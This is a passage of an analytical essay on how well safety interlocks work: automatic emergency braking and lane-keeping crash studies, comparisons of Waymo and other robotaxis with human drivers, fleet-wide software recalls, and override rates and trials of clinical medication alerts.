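Some older cars had a forward collision warning without automatic braking, so researchers can estimate how much the braking adds. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) compared cars that had only the warning and cars that had both systems with cars that had neither. This smaller study covered 47 million vehicles and 12 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce Front-to-Rear Crashes by 50%* (2022).

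| Equipment | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Reduction in those with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 16% | 19% |
| Warning and braking | 49% | 53% |

The version that could brake prevented about three times as many crashes as the version that only warned the driver. In the previous section's formula, the share of errors prevented is dr, where d is the share of errors detected and r is the share of warnings heeded. Automatic braking cannot prevent a crash that the system does not detect, so d must have been at least about 49% in the cars with braking. If the cars with only a warning had equally good detectors, r was at most 0.16/0.49, or about a third, so at least two in three warnings of a real crash did not prevent it.

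Some of the warnings probably came too late for anyone to react, as the example of the driver who takes 1.5 seconds suggests, so this result does not mean that drivers ignored them. The cars with only a warning may also have had simpler sensors or come from cheaper versions of a model, and either difference could make the brake look more effective than it is. The 2025 study did not repeat the comparison because so few newer cars had only the warning. Even so, the difference is large, and the brake works when the driver is looking elsewhere, which is when a driver most needs it.

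### Injuries and pedestrians

Emergency braking may prevent an injury even when it doesn't prevent the crash. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used the same vehicles and crashes, and grouped the crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved.

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
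| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The middle figure is higher than the first because it includes crashes that still happened but hurt people less. The study could not separate these from crashes that emergency braking prevented. Almost 90% of the crashes in the middle group involved only a suspected minor injury, and police officers, not doctors, judged how badly people were hurt.

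The reduction is smaller for the worst crashes. Many of these happen at high speed, where late braking removes only part of the energy, and some involve drunk or reckless drivers. PARTS also tried to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone but had too few for a stable result. The widely quoted claim that emergency braking halves rear-end crashes is well supported, but these data do not show that it halves deaths.

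The evidence that emergency braking protects pedestrians is much weaker. Pedestrians account for 18% of US traffic deaths, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The 2022 study did not detect an effect. With more data, PARTS estimated that pedestrian emergency braking reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. The raw counts imply a reduction of about 26%, so most of the apparent benefit disappeared after adjustment. Because this estimate depends so heavily on the adjustments, it deserves less confidence than the one for rear-end crashes.

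The figure may be low partly because pedestrians step out suddenly, often in the dark, giving the system less time to react than slowing traffic does. It may also be low because the study counted crashes with cyclists and people on scooters, whom some of the systems were never meant to detect. How often a car is hit from behind may also be a poor measure of how often it encounters pedestrians. PARTS found a similar reduction of 10% in fatal or serious crashes, but the interval ran from 1.5% to 17.8%.

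In the 2026 study, cars with pedestrian braking made up about 25% of the cars that hit a non-motorist, but 29% of those that hit a non-motorist aged 15 to 19. To explain the difference, PARTS suggested that teenagers may take more risks and appear in front of the sensors later, but it could not confirm this.

### Lane keeping and partial automation

Cars also have interlocks for steering. A lane departure warning alerts a driver drifting out of the lane, and lane keeping assistance briefly steers the car back. Lane centering steers continuously, so it is closer to partial automation. PARTS measured how much each reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

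| Equipment | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 2% | −1% to 5% |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4% | 1% to 8% |

The warning again had little effect by itself, and lane keeping, which intervenes, had little effect too. Drivers often switch these systems off, but PARTS knew only what equipment each car had when it left the factory. If half the drivers had switched lane keeping off, a 5% reduction across all cars would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who used it. The effect may also be larger in severe crashes. NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash, but the interval was wide, from 2% to 42%.

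Adding lane centering, which steers continuously, to systems that make brief steering corrections had no measurable benefit. The reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries was 11% with lane centering and 9% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied partial automation, which continuously controls speed and steering, in Nissan and BMW cars. They used insurance claims and police-reported crashes to compare cars that had only crash-avoidance features with cars that also had partial automation. The crash-avoidance features were associated with fewer crashes, but partial automation brought no clear further benefit.

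These studies could easily have missed a modest effect, because the researchers did not know whether the system was on when a crash happened. If drivers used partial automation for a tenth of their miles and it reduced crashes by 20% during those miles, total crashes would fall by only 2%, assuming the risk per mile was otherwise the same. A modest harm would be just as hard to detect, so the results don't settle whether poor monitoring by drivers makes these systems dangerous. The results do weaken the case for selling partial automation as a safety feature, since cars without it already had the benefits of emergency braking. The systems studied are also several generations old.

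Tesla publishes crash rates for miles driven with and without Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.29 million miles without it. These figures don't isolate the system's effect, because drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are less frequent. If cars crashed once per 6 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, a system used for all motorway driving and nowhere else would appear six times as safe even if it prevented no crashes. Tesla does count crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact, so the figures include last-second handovers. Isolating the system's effect would require comparing similar drivers on the same roads, with and without Autopilot.

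Regulators also collect reports of individual incidents. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets as well as highways but still requires a driver to watch the road. The agency cited 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights. Such reports identify a type of failure, but without the number of miles driven, they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate or compare the system with human drivers.

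Independent comparisons may become easier now that Tesla has contributed data to the partnership. NHTSA's *PARTS* lists it among the 13 carmakers that have done so, but it was not one of the nine in the studies of 2015–2023 cars.

### False braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when an emergency brake reacts to a shadow, a bridge or a vehicle in the next lane. NHTSA opened two investigations into complaints about phantom braking in February 2022. One covered about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs and began with 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. The agency expanded it in 2024 to nearly 3 million vehicles. The other covered about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, with 354 complaints over nine months and no reported crashes at that point. Many of the Tesla complaints concerned braking while Autopilot was controlling the speed, so they are evidence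 about partial automation as well as emergency braking.

The initial counts amount to one complaint per 6,000 or so Hondas and one per 1,200 Teslas. This fivefold difference is not a reliable measure of how the two systems compare, because few drivers file a complaint with a regulator and publicity can prompt many to do so at once. Some complaints may also describe correct braking for a danger that the driver did not see.

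Recalls are firmer evidence because the manufacturer has accepted that there is a defect. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in 2019 because their software could detect an obstacle that was not there and brake. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 after a software update that could trigger false warnings or sudden braking. When a company can update an interlock remotely, one faulty release can affect thousands of cars within a day.

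In the mileage data, PARTS found that cars with automatic emergency braking were hit from behind slightly less often than cars without it. If the brakes stopped cars for no reason often enough to cancel much of the benefit, those cars should have been hit more often. False braking may still have caused some crashes, but across those 18 models it caused too few to outweigh whatever reduced the total. The finding also removes one worry about the main 49% estimate. Extra rear impacts from false braking would have increased the number of control crashes among cars with the system, making it look more effective than it was.

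### Differences between buyers

In its early years, emergency braking was often an option or came with more expensive versions of a model, and people who chose it may have been more careful than those who did not. Adjusting for age, sex and type of vehicle accounts for only part of any such difference. A driver who keeps a long following distance hits fewer cars but may be hit from behind about as often as anyone else. With the ratio method, that driver's caution would look like an effect of emergency braking.

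Two of the PARTS results suggest that this bias is not large enough to explain the 49%. Careful buyers should also run off the road less often, yet cars with only a lane departure warning did so just 2% less than cars without any lane system, a difference that could be due to chance. PARTS also found that emergency braking was less effective on the road in models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests. Buyers' habits are unlikely to explain this, because few buyers know which models failed. Most of the reduction in rear-end crashes is therefore probably due to the system, though the true figure could be several points higher or lower than 49%.

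A slight difference in drivers' caution could, however, account for the smallest estimates, including all of the 4% or 5% for lane systems and perhaps the 9% for pedestrians.

Fleet comparisons also miss some effects of behavioural adaptation. The 49% figure already includes any extra front-to-rear crashes from closer following, but PARTS did not examine whether cars with emergency braking had more crashes of other kinds, such as running off the road.

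## Crash data on driverless cars

Researchers compare a robotaxi fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities, because there is no version of a robotaxi without the automation to compare it with. Since 2021, an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required operators to report their crashes, but no national rule requires them to report their mileage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so most of the reliable evidence is about its cars.

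### The IIHS study

The main independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways.

Crash data for human drivers and robotaxis are hard to compare because people and robotaxi companies report different things. People don't report around half of their crashes to the police, while until June 2025 robotaxi operators had to report any physical contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues therefore filtered the operators' reports.

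| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports to NHTSA from all operators | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, report to police | 159 |
| Waymo cars with no human driver among those | 64 |

In the fourth step, the researchers read each operator's description of the crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors to damage and no well-known name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

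The 64 crashes work out to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent (95% interval 68% to 89%).

These results depend heavily on the filter. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents before the fourth step, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. After filtering, they would need 203 crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 they left out, which seems unlikely. Across all operators, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the dismissed crashes and 68% of those that clearly counted. If the 16% also holds for Waymo's dismissed crashes, adding back the ones that involved police would still leave its crash rate about 44% below the human rate.

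| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

IIHS's press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate for Waymo in Austin 4% higher than the human rate. The difference hardly matters because it is based on only two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

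The San Francisco result is harder to interpret because the rate for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the suburbs, the true reduction is larger than 35%.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. That rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

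### Waymo's own figures

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes between vehicles that injured someone were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%) and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). No crash type was significantly more common than among human drivers, although the study could have missed a modest increase in the rarer types.

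Waymo keeps a public tally using the same methods, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
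| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it can do much less to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so the absence of any in that study is weak evidence of a lower rate. Even 271 million miles would produce only about six.

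### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers also built the benchmark behind those figures. They start with police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they multiply the human injury-crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This can raise the benchmark considerably, because busy central districts have higher crash rates.

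IIHS made neither adjustment, which makes it possible to estimate what they do.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS × 1.47 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the allowance for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as IIHS's, presumably because of the choice of area and the weighting. I'd be cautious about any single number for San Francisco, because IIHS includes suburbs where Waymo hardly drove, and Waymo's figure depends on its own model of where the risk lies.

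The two studies nevertheless found similar overall reductions in injury crashes, 81% in one and 82% in the other. Waymo's method counts about two and a half times as many injury crashes per mile for both its own cars and human drivers, so the ratio barely changes. The similar results suggest that the counting method has little effect on the overall reduction, but both studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

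Both also favour a car that may have no one inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty, which may explain part of the gap between 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. Empty cars probably do not explain most of the benefit, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo found the same 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment.

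### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 by Zoox, which Amazon owns. These counts can't be converted to crash rates, because companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early data collected by California regulators to compare driverless cars in San Francisco, and found that Cruise's had more crashes per mile than Waymo's. The data covered only about 750,000 miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo. Cruise ended driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

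In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" meant any crash worth reporting to police, the claim would be weak evidence of safety. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, drivers would average about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, and they would have none roughly one time in five.

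Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard. Without the mileage for each kind of driving, the crashes do not show whether the Cybercab is safer or less safe than a human driver.

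Zoox won US approval in July 2026 for a limited paid service in cars without a steering wheel, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). In August it released the framework behind its claim to be safer than human drivers, according to Popa's *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall* (2026). Outsiders can use the framework to examine Zoox's reasoning, but they still need data on crashes and miles driven to check the claim.

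Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from every operator and compared the driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times that among human drivers, and the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. The ratio was similar without Waymo, though much less certain. These comparisons don't show how often any company's cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

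Jang also found two problems with the federal data. Counts of towed vehicles exaggerate how severe robotaxi crashes are, because operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself. The companies' crash descriptions can also mislead. In 26 crashes the location of the damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the language model's classifications, based on the descriptions, matched in only seven. The IIHS researchers used the same kind of description, so their figures on who hit whom deserve less confidence than their total.

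### Faults shared by a whole fleet

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what others on the road will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

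The fault was widespread for about two months, while Waymo's cars were covering roughly two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. Nobody was hurt, so the fault does not appear in the injury statistics.

Human drivers also pass school buses, but they don't all start in the same week. If each of 3,000 drivers has a 1% chance of developing a dangerous habit in a given month, about 30 will develop it each month. If 3,000 cars share software that has a 1% chance of acquiring the same fault each month, usually none of them acquires it, and about once in eight years all of them do. Both groups average 30 new cases a month in the long run, but several years of crash data for the cars may not include a month when the fault appeared.

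Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

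Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had been adequate, since most of the incidents it had identified came after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. To compare this record with that of human drivers, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

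Other faults have come to light through unusual conditions:

- **Floods.** In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo restricted the whole fleet's operation that day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- **Roadworks.** Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.
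- **Smoke.** Zoox recalled the software on its 105 public-road robotaxis after one struggled in heavy smoke near a fire, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.
- **Lane crossing.** An earlier Zoox recall covered 332 vehicles that could cross into oncoming lanes near intersections, as reported in eWEEK's *Amazon's Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* (2025).

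The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a human driver's mistake, such as driving into a flood, does not trigger a recall. But the recalls do show that a fleet can have a low average crash rate even when every car in it has a fault.

### The two records side by side

Emergency braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by about 49%, but it does little about other kinds. Waymo estimates that front-to-rear crashes are about a quarter of all crashes. In the IIHS data, they account for 31% of human drivers' crash involvements on city streets. If every car had emergency braking, it would therefore prevent about 12% to 15% of all crashes.

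The 68% for Waymo is based on the number of crashed cars rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. In the table, each crash that a Waymo avoids being in counts as one avoided crash, which is reasonable as long as Waymos seldom hit each other.

The United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. We assume that cars with emergency braking drive a quarter of those miles, and the result rises or falls in proportion to that share.

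| | Emergency braking | Waymo's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in all crashes | About 12% | 68% |
| Crashes prevented per million miles | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Exposure | 800 billion miles a year | 271 million miles in total |
| Crashes prevented | About 180,000 a year | About 750 in total |

Per mile, the driverless car prevents about twelve times as many crashes as emergency braking. In total, emergency braking prevents far more, because it is in many more cars. To match that total, Waymo would have to drive about 65 billion miles a year, or 2% of all US driving. If its cars replaced average American driving instead of riskier city driving, the figure would be nearer 2.5%. Both estimates assume the 68% would hold in places where Waymo has never operated.

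Counting every crash equally probably undervalues driverless cars. Waymo reports large reductions in pedestrian and intersection crashes, which often cause severe injuries. By contrast, PARTS found that pedestrian emergency braking reduced crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists by only 9%.

The two designs also help each other. In the IIHS data, the other vehicle hit the Waymo in 13 of its 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same proportion holds for the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes in Waymo's later figures, emergency braking in the cars behind could prevent up to a fifth of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Many of those cars may already have it, which would reduce the gain.

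### What a fair benchmark would be

The choice between the two designs depends on how robotaxis compare with people driving modern cars with good interlocks. The average human driver is a poor benchmark for this because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It also includes old cars without emergency braking, whereas a robotaxi has automatic braking as part of its driving system. The average is still a sensible benchmark for whether Waymo has made the roads safer.

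The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

| Change to the comparison | Waymo's reduction in crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Weight the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city | 67% |
| Give every human driver emergency braking | About 63% |
| Remove impaired drivers, if they drive 2% of miles and have 20% of crashes | About 61% |
| Count only Waymo miles with a passenger, if 48% of miles are empty | About 39% |

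The braking estimate assumes that none of the human drivers already had the system, so it overstates the change. The figures for impaired drivers are only an illustration. Sober and attentive drivers would have to crash 68% less often than the average driver for the advantage to disappear.

Insurance data also suggest that Waymo's safety advantage is almost as large over newer vehicles as over vehicles overall. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than vehicles overall and 86% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. They had 92% and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, respectively.

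The adjustment for empty miles changes the result most. A private car always has someone in it, but a robotaxi drives empty to its next passenger, so replacing private trips with robotaxi trips may add traffic. The 48% in the table is the share of Waymo's crashed cars that were empty, and the share of its miles driven empty may differ. With all three adjustments, for braking, impairment and empty miles, the reduction falls to about 12%. The empty-mile adjustment is too large for a comparison with ordinary taxis, since they also drive empty between fares. With only the other two adjustments, the reduction is about 55%.

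Differences in where and when the cars drive could bias the result in either direction. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars spend more time on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and night driving is generally riskier. Waymo can also suspend service during a flood, when some people may still have to drive. No public source gives human mileage by speed limit and hour, so neither IIHS nor Waymo could adjust for these differences.

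A fairer study would follow professional drivers in recent cars with emergency braking, on the same streets and at the same hours as the robotaxis. It would record crashes by the same method in both groups, preferably with sensors, so that nobody has to guess which crashes a person would have reported. It would give results per passenger trip as well as per mile. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* did part of this by using human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark, but the driverless fleets had covered too few miles at the time to support more than a few firm conclusions. Waymo now has enough miles for such a study, but comparable data on the human drivers is missing.

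## Trials of medication alerts and other clinical warnings

Medical researchers can randomly assign clinicians to work with or without an interlock. This gives better evidence of cause and effect than crash studies, where researchers have to adjust for differences between drivers, cars and roads and can never be sure they have adjusted enough. So far, the medical trials have shown that warnings change what clinicians order and write down, but have found little benefit to patients.

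### How a prescribing alert works

A doctor orders a drug by choosing its name, dose and schedule on a screen. Software checks the order and the patient's record, including other prescriptions, allergies and sometimes test results, against a database of rules. One rule might list two drugs that can cause bleeding when taken together. If the order matches a rule, the software shows an alert.

*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes passive alerts, which need no response; soft stops, which the prescriber can close without making a decision; and hard stops, which require a response before the order can proceed. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves "hard stop" for an alert that prevents a dangerous order unless the prescriber takes a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. A hard stop in this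 stricter sense is a block, while passive alerts and soft stops are warnings. A doctor can typically override a warning by clicking a button and perhaps picking a reason from a menu.

These checks spread quickly in the United States because the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and later required them to keep drug-interaction and allergy checks switched on. The share of hospitals with certified records rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Some hospitals built the early systems themselves and tailored them to their own patients. Most hospitals now buy systems from vendors, and the alerts are less tailored.

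### Override rates and what they mean

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and estimated an override rate of 90% (95% interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a rate of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

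Doctors can have a high override rate without ignoring danger. In the earlier example, only 95 of 1,085 alarms were correct, so a doctor who judged every alarm perfectly would override 91% of them and still prevent every error the software detected. A doctor who dismissed nine in ten alarms at random would have almost the same override rate but prevent only a tenth of those errors. Override rates cover all warnings, so they don't measure the share r in the earlier formula, which covers only correct ones.

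Researchers tell these cases apart by asking experts to judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies that did this.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
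| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |
| Drugs risky for older people | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

Experts in the same study usually agreed closely, so the wide ranges probably reflect differences between alert systems, patients and the criteria for judging an override appropriate.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, including sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

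If 32% of all the overrides were inappropriate, prescribers overrode about 4,700 alerts that they should have heeded and accepted about 9,900. They would then have heeded at most about two-thirds of the correct warnings, well above what the 40% acceptance rate suggests. The true figure is lower if some of the accepted alerts were false alarms, and higher if other prescribers overrode more carefully than these 62.

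Many false alarms come from rules that take too little account of the patient. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed some of those overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of all the alerts were about combining two kinds of anticoagulant. The software looked for interactions over too long a period, so some of these patients had probably switched from one drug to the other rather than taken both at once. The software also ignored measurements such as the QTc interval, which is read from a heart trace and shows whether certain drugs put a patient at risk.

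Overriding an alert doesn't always mean that the doctor disagrees with it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. In 33% of the overrides, the stated reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, those alerts worked. But the stated reasons are weak evidence that they did, because doctors chose them from a menu, and a doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason clears the screen fastest.

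It is also hard to tell how many bad overrides are due to alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. If fatigue were the cause, doctors should override different types of alert at similar rates, whatever their relevance. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of those interactions. Showing fewer alerts would not fix that and might lead doctors to miss more dangers, but explaining the danger more clearly could help. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

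### A nearly hard stop

Between August 2006 and February 2007, a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop, an alert that comes close to blocking an order. The alert was for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The trial, published in 2010, assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the alert or the hospitals' standard practice.

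A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert within ten minutes. Clinicians with the nearly hard stop gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. They reordered the drug after the other 83 alerts, so the stop was not absolute.

The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed drugs that four patients needed immediately, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. When a dangerous combination is ordered, either order may be a mistake, or neither may be, and a rule that checks only for the pair cannot distinguish these cases.

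The nearly hard stop led clinicians to withdraw about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, or roughly 21 for each delay. The benefit is smaller than that ratio suggests, because most patients who take both drugs would not have had a serious bleed, and doctors can reduce the risk by testing the blood more often. If, for illustration, one in twenty of the withdrawn orders would have led to a serious bleed, the alert prevented about four bleeds and caused four delays. The trial measured orders, so it can't show whether patients were better off. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes the delays as unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome, whereas the trial's researchers called them clinically important.

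A later systematic review of hard stops, which TechTarget summarised, concluded that they have an important role but need careful introduction because they can prohibit an action outright. It recommended assessing possible harms and involving users throughout the design. In one of the studies it covered, clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably because they appeared rarely. If hard stops are rare and well chosen, a hospital can check each case and have a pharmacist ready to release the block, which it could not do for thousands of interaction alerts.

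### Fewer errors, but few proven benefits to patients

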